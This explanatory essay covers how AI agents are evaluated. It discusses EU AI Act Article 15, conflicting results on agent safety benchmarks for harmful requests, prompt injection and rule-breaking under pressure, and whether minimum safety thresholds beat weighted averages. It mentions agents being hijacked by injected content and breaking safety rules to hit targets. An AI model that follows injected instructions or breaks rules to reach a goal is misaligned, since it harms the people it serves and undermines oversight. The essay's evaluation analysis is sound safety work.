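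Article 15 of the EU AI Act covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, while other articles cover matters such as record-keeping and human oversight. Article 15 separates robustness from security much as engineers do. Its paragraph on robustness concerns errors and faults, including those that arise from a system's interaction with people "or other systems" (artificialintelligenceact.eu). The next paragraph concerns unauthorised third parties. Providers may achieve robustness through redundancy, such as backup plans, according to the European Commission's *Article 15*. The phrase about other systems covers interacting agents, but the article gives no method for testing them.

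These requirements do not apply yet. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the rules for high-risk systems will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. The law presumes that a provider who follows an official "harmonised" standard meets the corresponding requirement. By October 2026, the only such standard covered quality management, and the others were still in development.

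### Do tests with the same name measure the same thing?

Li and colleagues ran twelve models as single agents on four safety benchmarks. AgentHarm tests whether an agent carries out harmful requests, AgentDojo and InjecAgent test prompt injection, and ODCV-Bench tests whether agents break rules to reach their targets. The table shows five of the models, and a higher figure means a less safe model.

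| Model | AgentHarm | AgentDojo | InjecAgent | ODCV-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 4% | 100% | 0% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6% | 100% | 0% | 12% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6% | 100% | 0% | 45% |
| Grok 4.20 | 74% | 40% | 2% | 67% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | – | 92% | 42% | 16% |

Li and colleagues compared the rankings using Kendall's $W$, which is 1 if all the rankings are identical and averages 0.25 for four unrelated rankings. They report 0.10 ($p=0.94$) for the eleven models with complete results. Recalculating $W$ from the published scores, with the usual correction for ties, gives about 0.19, which is still no more agreement than expected by chance.

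They conclude that the choice of benchmark can lead to contradictory findings about safety. For most pairs of benchmarks, "contradictory" seems too strong. An agent that refuses harmful requests may still break rules under pressure, and a low $W$ would then only show that these are separate risks. The two injection tests are a clearer contradiction, because three leading models failed every attack on one and resisted every attack on the other. "Resistance to injection" in a safety report could therefore mean either result. The two tests' rankings can hardly be compared, though, because ten of the twelve models scored exactly zero on InjecAgent.

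The AgentDojo column also needs checking. Li and colleagues calculated it by subtracting a "security" score from 1. If that score already counted successful attacks, the subtraction reversed the ranking, and the models listed at 100% were the safest. Reversing the column raises $W$ to about 0.56, a level of agreement that would occur by chance less than 2% of the time. Li and colleagues defend the AgentDojo results on the grounds that models ranked similarly across most of its simulated workplaces, but this would be equally true if every ranking were reversed. Until someone checks what the score counted, the study is weak evidence that safety benchmarks disagree.

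"Resilience" means recovery after a disturbance in one study of teams and accuracy during a disturbance in another. A hospital comparing two suppliers' resilience scores should therefore ask which event each test counted and under what conditions.

### Combined scores or minimums

A buyer who has to choose between two systems may want one number for each. Raza and colleagues proposed a "trustworthiness score" for agentic systems in 2025. A typical combined score is a weighted average, which accepts a system if

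$$\sum_i w_i x_i\ge c$$

where $x_i$ is the score for property $i$, $w_i$ is its weight and $c$ is the pass mark. The alternative is to require $x_i\ge m_i$ for every property, where $m_i$ is that property's minimum.

Suppose one dispatcher scores 0.95 on each of four properties and 0.60 on safety, while another scores 0.85 on all five. With equal weights, the first has the higher average, 0.88 to 0.85, but a minimum safety score of 0.80 would rule it out. The best reason to set minimum scores where serious harm is possible is that averaging lets faster deliveries offset injuries, even though the patients who get their medicine sooner are not the people the robots injure.

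Minimums do not rank the systems that pass, and they give a supplier no reason to exceed them. Some combinations of minimums may be impossible to meet, such as very strong differential privacy together with exact counts for small wards. Testing many minimums also rejects some good systems by accident. If a system meets nine minimums but each test has an independent 5% chance of wrongly failing it, the system has a 37% chance of failing at least one test.

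It therefore makes sense to set minimums only for harms that no benefit can offset, and to use declared weights to choose among the systems that pass. Raza and colleagues' 2026 framework comes close to this. It scores eight dimensions separately from 0 to 4, and anyone who combines them must declare and justify the weights before scoring. If at least 20% of an agent's actions are unsafe, its safety score is 0 whatever its other results. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) adds that fixed programs should check hard rules where possible, and that language-model judges should be used only for softer assessments.

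A minimum protects people only if it applies to the right quantity. The 2026 framework defines a measure for teams, not yet in use, that divides all the agents' unsafe actions by all their actions. Suppose the hospital's dispatcher breaks a safety rule in 20 of its 100 actions. On its own, it scores 0 for safety. If two other agents join it and together take 400 harmless actions, the team's rate is 4%, which would be "excellent" under the framework's default bands, even though the dispatcher is as dangerous as before. The hospital should instead limit serious violations per delivery, check each agent separately as well as the team, and apply the limit to the upper confidence bound on the rate.
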